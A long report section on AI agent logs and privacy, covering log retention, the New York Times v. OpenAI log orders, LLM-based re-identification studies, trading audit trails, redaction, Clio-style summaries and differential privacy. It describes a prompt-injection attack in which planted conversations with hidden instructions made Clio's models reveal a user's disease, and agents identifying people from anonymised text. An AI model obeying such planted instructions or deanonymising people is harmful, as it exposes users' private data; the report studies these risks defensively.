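The table shows, for each policy, whether a record of the agent's 6 May laptop purchase would remain when the dispute began.

| Policy | 10 days (16 May) | 60 days (5 July) | 8 months (6 January) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversation that the buyer kept | Yes | Yes | Yes |
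| ChatGPT conversation that the buyer deleted on 6 May | Perhaps at OpenAI, but not in the account | No, barring an exception | No, barring an exception |
| ChatGPT agent conversation that the buyer deleted on 6 May | Perhaps at OpenAI, but not in the account | Perhaps at OpenAI, but not in the account | No, barring an exception |
| OpenAI's default abuse log for a deployer's agent | Probably | No, barring an exception | No, barring an exception |
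| Zero retention | Only in the deployer's own log | Only in the deployer's own log | Only in the deployer's own log |
| Claude conversation that Anthropic flagged | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| The AI Act's six-month minimum, if it applied | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |

After ten days, an investigator has a good chance of finding a record and the model that made the choice. The abuse log could be valuable because it may contain the prompts as OpenAI received them, including the offers the scaffold passed on. But OpenAI keeps the log to enforce its rules, and the buyer has no easy way to get it from a company they may never have dealt with.

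After 60 days, much of the remaining evidence depends on whether the buyer deleted records from their account. If they kept a ChatGPT agent conversation, its screenshots could show whether B's offer appeared on the screen. They would not show the agent's memory as it was on 6 May or everything the model received.

The saved conversation could still exist after eight months, but the merchants may have deleted their logs and the model may have been retired. The investigator could then read what happened but not test why it happened.

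Flagged content is kept longest when the user is suspected of misuse. Overpaying by 90 euros doesn't break any usage rule, so it wouldn't trigger this longer retention. A retention policy designed to catch dangerous users will therefore rarely preserve the records needed to investigate an agent's poor service.

### The New York Times case

A court can stop a company from deleting its logs. In a New York copyright case, The New York Times and other plaintiffs are suing OpenAI over its use of their work to train its models. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and separately store output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that these included chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data covered by legal rights to erasure.

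The court reasoned that even short-lived data can become important once a lawsuit begins, for example to judge whether a sample of logs is representative. It said it was too early to weigh the burden on OpenAI and its users, and refused to reconsider a few days later. Waiting for a full argument would have risked losing the data permanently.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) called the demand sweeping and unnecessary. The company objected that the plaintiffs were only speculating that the chats might help their case, and that keeping them indefinitely broke its promise to delete them within 30 days. The order covered free ChatGPT and most individual subscriptions, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions or business customers with zero retention, so ordinary consumers had less protection than large organisations.

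The order also conflicted with European law. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers duties under EU or member state law, so an order from a US court does not automatically qualify. In October 2025 the court approved an agreement that ended the continuing duty as of 26 September and excluded conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI still had to keep other data it had already set aside. It said it was storing limited data from April to September 2025 and that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it.

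Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that in July 2025 the plaintiffs also asked to see a sample of 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying information removed, and the plaintiffs accepted. In October OpenAI proposed to search those 20 million and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, arguing that this would better protect its users. The plaintiffs insisted on the whole sample.

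On 7 November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she refused to reconsider in December because OpenAI had presented no new facts and had not shown how users' privacy was at risk despite the safeguards. District Judge Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026.

The judges relied on three protections: the sample was tiny compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a court order restricted its use. They also held that conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles could matter because they might support OpenAI's fair use defence. OpenAI cited an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls, but Judge Stein found the privacy interests in that case much stronger, since ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily.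 He also rejected the argument that the court had to choose the least burdensome method.

A good argument for giving the plaintiffs the whole sample is that they could not have checked whether a search run by OpenAI had missed anything. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had the same problem when OpenAI selected their first transcripts. But the users whose conversations were in the sample were not parties to the lawsuit, and Data Privacy and Security Insider warns that de-identification reduces but does not remove the risk to them.

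Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce another 88 million logs. They date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop its models from reproducing protected books and articles. Her short order left the detailed reasons for a later opinion. Together, the two orders cover up to 108 million logs, close to the 120 million the plaintiffs first requested.

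The older logs are useful to the plaintiffs because they show how the system behaved before it changed, which is also why the laptop's buyer needs an old log. But few ChatGPT users could have expected their conversations to become evidence in a lawsuit about newspaper articles. Agent logs could reveal even more, since they may include screenshots of bank accounts and the contents of inboxes. A company can't hand over what it lawfully deleted before a dispute began, so every extra month of retention increases what a later lawsuit could expose.

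### Keeping less for longer

Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for a particular user, region or product. Agent deployers could use the same controls for complaints. When the buyer disputes the purchase, the deployer would immediately preserve that run and any earlier run that wrote to the memory it used. Everyone else's logs would expire as usual.

The deployer could also delete a log in stages, for example by keeping the full contexts for 90 days and after that only the model version, the offer prices, the approval and the fingerprints of the deleted content. If the content is stored outside the hash chain, deleting it leaves the chain intact. The deployer should log each deletion with its date and the rule that required it, so that an investigator doesn't mistake routine deletion for tampering.

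The right period also depends on how long the model will be available. The full context is most useful for a rerun, so once the original model is gone, the deployer has less reason to keep all the personal data in that context. For a shopping agent, 90 days of full logs seems a reasonable starting point. A hiring agent may need longer, at least for the context of its final decision on each applicant.

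## What do many users' pooled records reveal about those users?

The logs of one laptop purchase can't show whether the agent generally favours merchant A. Finding such a pattern requires records of many purchases. *Pooled records* are activity logs collected from many users for comparison.

Suppose merchants A and B make equally good offers in a set of purchases, so an unbiased agent should choose A half the time. A's share of n purchases will still vary by chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

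√(0.5 × 0.5 / n).

The standard error is about 11 percentage points for 20 purchases and 1.6 points for 1,000. If the agent actually picks A 58% of the time, 20 records are too few to distinguish this 8-point lean from luck, because an unbiased agent would pick A at least 12 times in a quarter of such samples. With 1,000 records, the lean is five times the standard error, and chance alone would produce it less than once in a million samples.

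A common rule of thumb is to take a lean seriously if it is at least twice the standard error. Detecting a lean of size d then takes about 1/d² records, or 156 for a lean of 8 percentage points and 2,500 for 2 points. Someone who made twenty such purchases a year would need almost eight years to collect 156 records, and the deployer would probably have replaced the model long before then.

Rerunning one purchase 1,000 times could reveal a bias in how the agent makes that purchase, if the model were still available. It would not show whether the bias extends to other products or whether the agent serves some customers worse than others. Chan and colleagues suggest further uses for combined logs, such as modelling how a malfunction could spread through a network of agents.

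A and B will seldom make equally good offers. If A delivers faster, an unbiased agent will often choose A for that reason. A fair test for favouritism therefore requires records of the prices, the delivery times and what each principal wanted, including any stored preferences, and these details put the users at risk.

### What a pool of agent logs contains

The log of the laptop purchase contains a delivery address and a payment. If the agent checked when someone would be home, the log may also contain the buyer's calendar for that week, including any doctor's appointments. Over a year, the same person's logs could show where they travel, what they read, which medicines they order and who they meet.

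Some of the information in pooled logs concerns people other than the users, such as a friend whose message the agent may have copied while looking for a receipt. The friend never agreed to the deployer's terms and probably doesn't know that the log exists. If a million users' logs each contain messages from five other people, the pool could hold information about as many as five million people who never used the service.

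The pool would also contain each principal's reservation price, which is the highest price they were willing to pay. Revealing it reduces the principal's privacy and can also directly cost them money.

Suppose merchant A would sell the laptop for anything above 1,020 euros and the buyer would pay up to 1,200. Any price in between is better for both than no sale, and they bargain over how to split the 180-euro difference. At 1,140 euros, the buyer gains 60 euros and A gains 120. If A knew the buyer's limit, it could ask for 1,199 euros, and a buyer's agent that only checks the limit would accept. The buyer would then pay 59 euros more, even if A never learned their name.

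Competition reduces this danger. If B offers the laptop for 1,050 euros and the agent compares prices properly, A can't charge 1,199. The principal is likely to lose more when they have few alternatives, for example when renting a particular flat. In a salary negotiation, the secret is the lowest pay the applicant would accept.

A pool can also hurt people whose records are not in it. A merchant might learn from the limits of 10,000 laptop buyers that people who need delivery by Friday will usually pay more. It could then charge a higher price to any customer in a hurry. Removing names from the pool would not prevent this.

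Who gains from the pooled records depends on who can read them. If they included records from merchants' own agents, buyers could use them to find the lowest prices those merchants accept. A deployer that served both sides would know the most each buyer would pay and the least each merchant would accept. Buyers who worried about this might give their agents a limit below what they would really pay, but the agents could then miss purchases the buyers would have been happy with.

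### Why removing names is not enough

Removing names, addresses and account numbers before pooling the logs may not stop someone from working out who the users are. Researchers have known for decades that such re-identification is possible. In 2000, Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, sex and date of birth identify about 87% of Americans. A later study found that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

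Re-identifying people from free text used to take a skilled investigator hours. Four studies from 2026 tested whether AI agents can do it cheaply.

Three of the studies focused on the same interviews, and the fourth also included some of them. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI system had asked professionals how they use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. In January, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists. A model classified 24 of them as mentioning a published work, and an agent then searched the web for that work. It rated seven matches as "very high" confidence. Li checked all seven by hand and accepted six. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

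A match with a publication does not always identify the interviewee, because a paper can have many authors. But some of the six works were theses, which have only one. Li notes that participants doubted their own technical skills, criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the removal of details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

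In February 2026, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues searched for 33 of the same scientists (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*). Their agent named 11 people, but they rejected two because the transcripts contradicted the academic profiles the agent had found. They caution that nobody can fully verify their count of nine or Li's count.

The researchers also ran a test with known answers, using 338 users of the online forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed direct identifiers and gave the summary to the agent. It identified 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. When it gave a name, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost one to four dollars. People who link to their LinkedIn profile are probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous, so the success rate would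 be lower for many other users.

In October, *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) ran the largest test of the interviews, searching for all 1,250 participants. The first pass produced a high-confidence candidate for 124 transcripts, but only 61 of these candidates were named individuals. In 60 cases the model had found Anthropic's published dataset instead of a person, and in three it had found a business.

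Wen and Li then repeated the searches and accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, with high confidence in at least two. They also searched again for the 60 cases that had led to the dataset, and 11 of these now led to a person. In total, 43 transcripts passed, or 3.4%. These matches are not strictly confirmed, because Anthropic did not publish the participants' names and a model can make the same mistake three times.

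The table separates the candidates from the matches that survived checking.

| Study | Records searched | Candidates | Accepted matches | How they were checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 interviews | 7 | 6 | By hand |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 interviews | 11 | 9 | By hand |
| Wen and Li | 1,250 interviews | 124, of which 61 were people | 43 | Repeated searches |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News users | 251 | 226 | Known identities |

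To measure success more reliably, Wen and Li also created 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people. The five best set-ups named the right person in 47–48% of them. Three models that anyone can download identified 15–28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training. On average, the models correctly identified about half of the professors with high confidence, but only 6% of the actors. All of these people had public web pages, so the figures do not apply to the general population.

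Wen and Li then used standard software to mask names of people, places and organisations in 143 of the transcripts in which at least one set-up had already identified the person. Average accuracy fell only from 75% to 62%, and at least one set-up still identified the person in 85% of the transcripts. Much of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's role together with a project and a time period. The software might remove the name of an opera house from an agent's log but leave "I'm the principal cellist and need a quiet laptop for recording".

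Wrong identifications are harmful too. When a model had the right person in its search results but chose someone else, it usually named a specific stranger, who could suffer if the record concerned debts or an illness.

### How well the evidence applies to agent logs

Unlike a shopping agent's logs, these interviews contain detailed descriptions of people's work, because the interviewer asked for them. Scientists also publish their work, so a search engine can find publications that match what they described, while a laptop purchase has no publication to match.

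Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, used material closer to agent logs. From 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, they selected 30 conversations that seemed relevant to privacy, then masked the names, email addresses and file paths in them. They gave all 30 to an agent with web search, which combined clues about a workplace, a research topic, a rough location and the timing of events. The agent correctly named one person. The researchers could confirm this because the sessions came from a group of at most 12 people they knew. Most of the other conversations led only to a broad group of candidates.

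One identification from 30 selected conversations is weak evidence about how often identification would happen elsewhere. The conversations also lacked the tool calls, payments and stored memory found in an agent's log. SWE-chat, a 2026 research collection, does contain real users' sessions with programming agents. Wen and Li cite it as an example of a dataset that relies on masking names and similar details. But programming sessions probably reveal less about a person's home life than shopping or travel bookings do.

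Ko and colleagues also tested search histories, which resemble the searches an agent makes for its principal. The internet company AOL had published the histories in 2006 without users' names. The researchers chose 40 long histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, excluding any in which users had openly identified themselves. Their agent found ten people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public sources. Identifying the person behind a history also links them to any searches it contains about illness, lawsuits or money trouble.

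Records without free text can identify people too. Ko and colleagues took the film ratings of 1,000 anonymous Netflix customers and gave an agent two of one customer's ratings, with the dates shifted by up to three weeks and some scores changed. GPT-5 picked the right customer 79% of the time, Claude 4.5 did so 53% of the time, and an older method designed for the task did so 56–60% of the time. With eight ratings, both models were right at least 97% of the time.

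For the laptop purchase, merchant A wouldn't need an AI system at all, because it already has a list of orders with names. Suppose A receives 300 orders a day at random times. The chance that no other order arrived in the same minute is

e^(−300/1,440) ≈ 81%.

The purchase time, 14:03, would therefore usually be enough to match a nameless log to a customer, and the price of 1,140 euros would identify the customer in most of the remaining cases. A would then know the buyer's limit of 1,200 euros and whatever else the log contained. Anyone deciding who may see pooled records has to consider what each viewer already knows.

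An analyst could identify people by accident. In another experiment by Ko and colleagues, agents received two small tables, one with names or customer numbers and one without, and exactly one person appeared in both. The user asked only a routine business question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the person's two records in 46 of 60 tests, and GPT-5 did so in eight. An auditor who gave an AI agent pooled logs and a merchant's customer list to check for favouritism might receive users' identities without asking for them.

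The judges in the New York Times case relied partly on de-identification when they ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs. These studies suggest that de-identification offers limited protection for free text. They do not give a re-identification rate for those logs or a shopping agent's, since nearly all of them selected people or records that seemed likely to be identifiable.

### A national pool of trading records

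The United States already has a very large pool of records, the Consolidated Audit Trail, which collects orders and trades in shares and options from across the country's markets. Its history shows what regulators gain from pooling records and how hard it is to agree on what personal data the pool should contain.

Before the Consolidated Audit Trail existed, regulators had to combine data from many incomplete systems. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), this made it impractical to follow an order as brokers split it up, combined it with others and sent it from one market to another. The SEC therefore required the exchanges in 2012 to plan a single system. It approved the plan in 2016, and the system was fully running by July 2024.

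The original plan included personal data so that regulators could quickly identify who was behind suspicious trades. The system stored these data separately from the trades, which carried only a customer number. That number is the same for all of a person's accounts, so regulators can follow one investor across several brokers and exchanges without knowing their name. An investor who placed suspicious orders through three brokers might look harmless to each.

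Industry groups objected to including personal data in the pool. Kenneth Bentsen of SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, called the pool a target for cybercriminals, according to Markets Media's *SEC Removes Personally Identifiable Information From CAT*. The American Securities Association argued that collecting the data violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches (the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026)).

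The SEC removed the data in three stages:

- In 2020, it exempted firms from reporting individuals' social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers.
- In February 2025, it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of most American investors.
- In January 2026, it approved the permanent removal of these details for all customers, including foreigners and companies, and the deletion of those already stored.

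SEC Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw opposed the 2025 change. "We are wiping away the fingerprints from the scene of the crime," she said, according to CFO Brew's *SEC eliminates collection of names, addresses from Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). She argued that it would make suspicious activity harder to understand and market disruptions harder to stop.

The customer number remains, so regulators can still see all of one person's trades together. To learn who the person is, they have to ask a broker through an older request system, which gives brokers ten business days to answer. That delay matters if someone is manipulating a market today, but much less if an investigator is studying last year's trades.

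A pool of agent records could similarly identify each user by a number and leave the names with the deployers. A consumer authority could then check for favouritism without knowing who anyone was. But if it needed a name, it would have to ask the deployer, which might be the company under investigation. Removing names would also protect users less than it protects investors, because a trade record consists mostly of fixed fields, while an agent's log is full of text that can identify someone.

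Even without names, the trading records remain sensitive. In April 2026, the SEC asked the public whether collecting them still raised privacy concerns, and how to stop its own staff or the exchanges' staff from targeting people for personal, competitive or political reasons. Existing rules forbid commercial use of the pooled records and bar private litigants from using them. Similar rules for pooled agent records would stop merchants from using them to learn buyers' limits, and would keep them out of lawsuits like the one over ChatGPT's logs.

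The pool has also cost far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC estimated about $56 million a year, but the initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Trading volumes had grown much faster than expected.

On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail and run it with money from Congress instead of the industry. Brokers and exchanges would report largely the same data directly to the SEC or an organisation it appoints (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The American Securities Association's president, Chris Iacovella, welcomed the proposal, although he had long criticised the system as "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed Americans to government surveillance. The change would make one body clearly responsible for the pooled data, but the government would hold that data directly. The public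 can comment until 25 January 2027 (Legis1, 2026, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*).

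## Can agent records be compared without exposing the people in them?

An auditor checking whether the shopping agent favours merchant A needs records of many purchases, but doesn't need to know who the buyers are. Removing names is not enough to hide the buyers' identities. Stronger protections remove more from each record, release only summaries or statistics, or keep the records away from the auditor, but all of them limit what the auditor can find out.

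### Redacting the record

The simplest protection is to delete sensitive details before saving a record, because nobody can later leak or demand data that was never saved. Chronicle, the recorder that Chawla and Koul built for testing repairs, removes secrets and changeable values this way. It keeps the record's structure, so a test can still check which tool the agent called and whether the tool refused a forbidden action.

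But whoever sets the redaction rules has to guess what a later investigation will need. For the laptop purchase, an obvious rule would replace the buyer's budget and address with labels, so the request would read "buy this laptop for at most [AMOUNT]". Playback would still return the recorded answers, but a rerun might produce a question about the missing limit instead of a purchase. The auditor also couldn't compare the price with the budget, or B's delivery terms with the address.

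In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what redaction protects and what it destroys. They ran three scripted data-processing workflows with invented customers and introduced faults into 210 of 240 runs. A diagnostic program received a version of each run's record and proposed a repair. In one case, a workflow should have returned 64 records belonging to one customer but returned 16 belonging to another. To fix this fault, the program had to notice that the records belonged to the wrong customer, but it didn't need to know who either customer was.

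| What the diagnostic program received | Correct output (of 210 faulty runs) | Customer's identifier exposed (of 240 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 210 | 240 |
| Record without text that looked like an identifier | 140 | 163 |
| Record without the fields for identity | 140 | 226 |
| Record with consistent placeholders | 210 | 0 |
| Comparison results | 210 | 0 |

The two ordinary kinds of redaction lost a third of the correct outputs and still exposed most customers, often because a notification contained an encoded copy of their email address. A *consistent placeholder* replaces a customer's identifiers with the same code wherever they appear in a run, so the program can detect that two codes differ. *Comparison results* come from someone with access to the originals, who compares them and reports only the outcome, such as "none of these records belong to the requested customer".

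In the laptop log, two comparison results could be "price within budget: yes" and "B delivers to this address: no". They would answer two of the auditor's questions without revealing the budget or the address. But comparison results help only with questions that somebody thought of in advance. Xu and colleagues tried a separately written diagnostic program on 42 faulty runs. It succeeded in all 42 with placeholders but in only 39 with comparison results.

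Placeholders are harder to design for prices, because the auditor needs to know which price is higher. Multiplying all the prices in a run by the same secret number would preserve their order, but anyone who knew merchant A's public price could work out that number and then the buyer's budget.

The zeros in the table apply only to the types of identifier that Xu and colleagues designed their placeholders to cover. An attacker who knew how many rows each customer had could still single out the customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever version of the record they saw. Removing seven count fields from the comparison results stopped this attack without losing any correct outputs from the original program.

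How long a placeholder lasts also matters. If the buyer keeps the same code all year, the auditor can trace the note about B's late delivery back to the purchase in March, but a year of purchases is much easier to match to a person than one purchase. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, codes that stayed the same let a program perfectly distinguish pairs of records with the same customer and input from other pairs. Using a new code for each run made this harder in all three workflows, though in one the program still did it almost perfectly.

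Some audit questions can be answered almost as well from redacted records. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tested a method for tracing which of several cooperating agents had produced each part of a text. Replacing names, email addresses and phone numbers with labels barely affected the method's accuracy, except for small drops in two of the more complex arrangements of agents.

Redaction can also protect a deployer's know-how, which may make the deployer more willing to share logs. The method in *RedAct* (2026) kept 91–97% of the final answers, tool names and other audit fields that were checked. It removed about 71% of the key items that could help someone copy the agent's skills. Because the rest stayed in the logs, a deployer with a valuable system prompt might still object.

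To prepare for later complaints, the deployer could keep a *sealed original*, an encrypted copy of the full log whose key someone else holds. If the buyer complained, the key holder would unlock that run, and the auditor could check it against a fingerprint in the hash chain. Destroying the key would make every copy unreadable, including backups. But the personal data still exist until the key is destroyed, so the deployer needs a legal reason to keep them and has to trust the key holder.

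### Summaries in place of records

An auditor looking for common problems may not need individual records at all. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without reading their conversations. It works in five steps:

1. A language model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
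2. Software groups answers with similar meanings and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A model reads a sample of answers from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private information.
4. Another check by a model removes any group whose description still contains private information.
5. The system arranges the remaining groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

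For the shopping agent, the question might be why it passed over a cheaper offer. One group might be "avoided a merchant because of an old delivery complaint", and the size of that group would show whether the laptop buyer's experience was common.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam, which no single conversation would have revealed.

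These protections depend on language models following instructions. Tamkin and colleagues did not use a formal guarantee such as differential privacy because it is hard to apply to detailed written descriptions.

A badly designed summary can easily reveal private details. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) created 3,000 artificial conversations and planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in many of them. When summaries of groups of conversations quoted examples, they leaked a planted string in 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Mehta then published only groups of at least 25 conversations and deleted text that looked like an identifier. The leaks stopped, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32.

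This was an easy test for the defence, because the deletion rules included patterns that matched the planted strings. It also didn't test Clio, whose instructions forbid this kind of copying. The lost groups matter to an auditor, because a fault that affects only a few users will often be in a small group.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio. The attacker added conversations to the data containing hidden instructions that caused Clio's models to reveal something about a particular user. The targets were 100 invented medical conversations, mixed with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease.

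Guesses based on those facts alone were right for 22% of targets. With Clio's output, the best version of the attack was right for 39% when Clio used Claude models and 81% when it used Qwen models. A more cautious version named a disease only when the output seemed to reveal one. With Claude models it named 17 diseases, all correctly, and with Qwen models it named 65, 64 of them correctly.

Clio's final privacy check flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which Annamalai and colleagues had extracted a disease. It gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score, often because they contained no names or locations.

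The attack became much less effective in larger datasets. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the cautious version revealed the disease of 26% of targets when the dataset held 1,000 other conversations, 8% when it held 10,000 and 2% when it held 100,000.

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk, questioned how feasible the attack was and described defences it was exploring. In August 2026 Anthropic published summaries from a project in which outside researchers used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from these summaries and failed. The team did link one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

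The appendix calls planted conversations possible but impractical. An attacker wouldn't know the research question or the dates in advance, and the planted conversations would have to get through random sampling, the minimum group size and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the study's design beforehand. The Imperial team worked from finished summaries, so its failure to identify anyone is only weak evidence that this attack would fail.

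Anthropic is probably right that a random sample of Claude's enormous traffic poses little danger to any one user. An audit of laptop purchases could be riskier, because it might cover only a few thousand runs. Planting text in the logs could also be easier, because an agent's log contains the pages it visited and any merchant can hide instructions on its own page.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy doesn't depend on a model obeying instructions. It limits how much any one record can affect the published result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. Take any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set E of possible results. A randomised method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

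Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding or removing a record can make a result at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy. The guarantee holds whatever else the reader knows, including merchant A's list of orders.

To publish a count, one can add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero. The scale of the noise is

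b = Δ/ε,

where Δ, the *sensitivity*, is the most that one person can change the count. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × b.

Suppose each user contributes one purchase, and the auditor wants to know how many went to A. One person can change this count by at most 1, so with ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 purchases. Among 1,000 users, that is 0.14 percentage points, far less than the sampling standard error of 1.6 points. The auditor could easily detect an agent that chose A 58% of the time instead of 50%. Among 20 users, the noise is 7 points, added to a standard error of 11 points.

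If each user can contribute up to 50 purchases, the sensitivity rises to 50 and the standard deviation to about 71 purchases. The noise depends on the highest number a user may contribute, even if most contribute far fewer:

| Users | Purchases in total | Most per user | Noise in A's share (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.14 points |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 1.4 points |
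| 20 | 100 | 50 | 71 points |

The auditor could reduce the noise by using at most five purchases per user, but this discards data about frequent buyers, whose agents probably have the most stored memories. A limit that is too low distorts the result, while one that is too high adds unnecessary noise. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes a Google system that can choose such limits automatically. It privately estimates the 83rd percentile of users' contributions from part of the data, then uses the rest for the analysis.

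One could also protect each purchase instead of each user. The noise would then stay small, but for someone with 50 purchases, an ε of 1 per purchase adds up to 50. Since e⁵⁰ is about 5 × 10²¹, that person would have practically no guarantee.

The ε values of separate questions also add up. If an auditor wants ten counts with a total ε of 1, each gets 0.1 and has ten times as much noise as a single count with an ε of 1. An auditor therefore can't keep querying the data until something interesting turns up.

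### Differential privacy for conversations

Urania applies differential privacy to summaries like Clio's. It adds noise when it groups the conversations and when it counts them. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the final summary receives only the most common keywords, so it can't quote a conversation.

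Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania with ε = 25, a much weaker guarantee than real systems normally use. The share of correct answers from the cautious attack fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the model. At ε = 50, the share was between 58% and 100%, so the label "differentially private" means little without the value of ε. Urania's summaries also cover fewer topics than those of a system without the guarantee.

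Google has since used Urania on real data. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. All the published statistics together have an ε of at most 0.04, so including one conversation can make any result at most about 4% more likely. For someone with 50 conversations, the limit on ε would be 2, so including all of them could make a result up to 7.4 times as likely.

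The researchers couldn't read the conversations to check the model's classifications. They also couldn't see whether someone had come back with another request. Such data might show that the shopping agent often avoids merchants with late deliveries, but not that a mistaken note in March affected the same buyer's purchases for months.

Newer methods address some of these limits. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) combines each user's conversations and caps their total influence, so the privacy guarantee covers all of them together. *CALLIOPE* (2026) builds its list of topics from common keywords instead of first grouping conversations by numerical measures of their meaning.

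### Bringing the question to the data

Differential privacy still requires someone to process the original records. A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and can prove which program it is running. In Google's system, a phone encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process it. A key service, which also runs in an enclave, gives the decryption key only to those programs. The programs' code is public, and they release only differentially private results.

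*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google used this to learn what people record with its Recorder app. A language model inside the enclave sorted transcripts by topic, and Google received only noisy totals. Even if Google had asked a question designed to single out one user, the totals wouldn't have revealed the answer. Lagzdin and Ramage give an ε of 1 per user, but Cheu and colleagues say the system protects each upload separately. The two guarantees are the same only if each user uploads once.

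An enclave could let an auditor combine the shopping agent's logs with merchants' price records without the deployer or the merchants seeing each other's data. But the enclave can prove only which program ran, not that the records were complete. A deployer that took commissions from A could leave out the most suspicious purchases, unless the auditor had timestamped fingerprints of all the logs.

Google's system doesn't yet prevent leaks through the size of encrypted data, the timing of programs or their patterns of memory use. Users also have to trust the maker of the hardware. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes how to depend less on any one party by combining enclaves with a cryptographic method that lets Google obtain only aggregated results.

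A simpler approach is for the operator to run an auditor's questions on its own servers. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from Claude or its programming tool, Claude Code, this way. They chose their own questions and could publish findings that Anthropic disliked, but they received only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations.

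The outside researchers had trouble checking their questions. Anthropic normally refines a question over several weeks, but repeating the privacy review each time would have taken them too long. They tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, so some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on the real data.

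The wording of a question can also create a false pattern. Anthropic warns that if Claude is asked to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. An auditor who asked why the agent favoured a merchant would get a reason for every purchase, so the question needs to allow the answer "no sign of favouritism".

On-site queries protect users from the auditor, but they make the auditor depend on the company under investigation. Anthropic reviewed all the group descriptions before releasing them, altered or removed fewer than 5% in each study, and told the researchers which ones and why. That may be fine for research on how people use AI, but an auditor looking for secret commissions should not have to let the deployer edit the results.

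An approved intermediary, such as an independent audit firm, could read the full logs and release only its findings. It could check a summary against a sample of real runs and follow up anything unexpected, which neither an enclave nor a fixed query allows. However, more people would see private data, and reading long logs would take them a lot of time. This still seems the best option for investigating the deployer itself, provided the intermediary chooses which logs to examine.

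### Testing the agent with invented users

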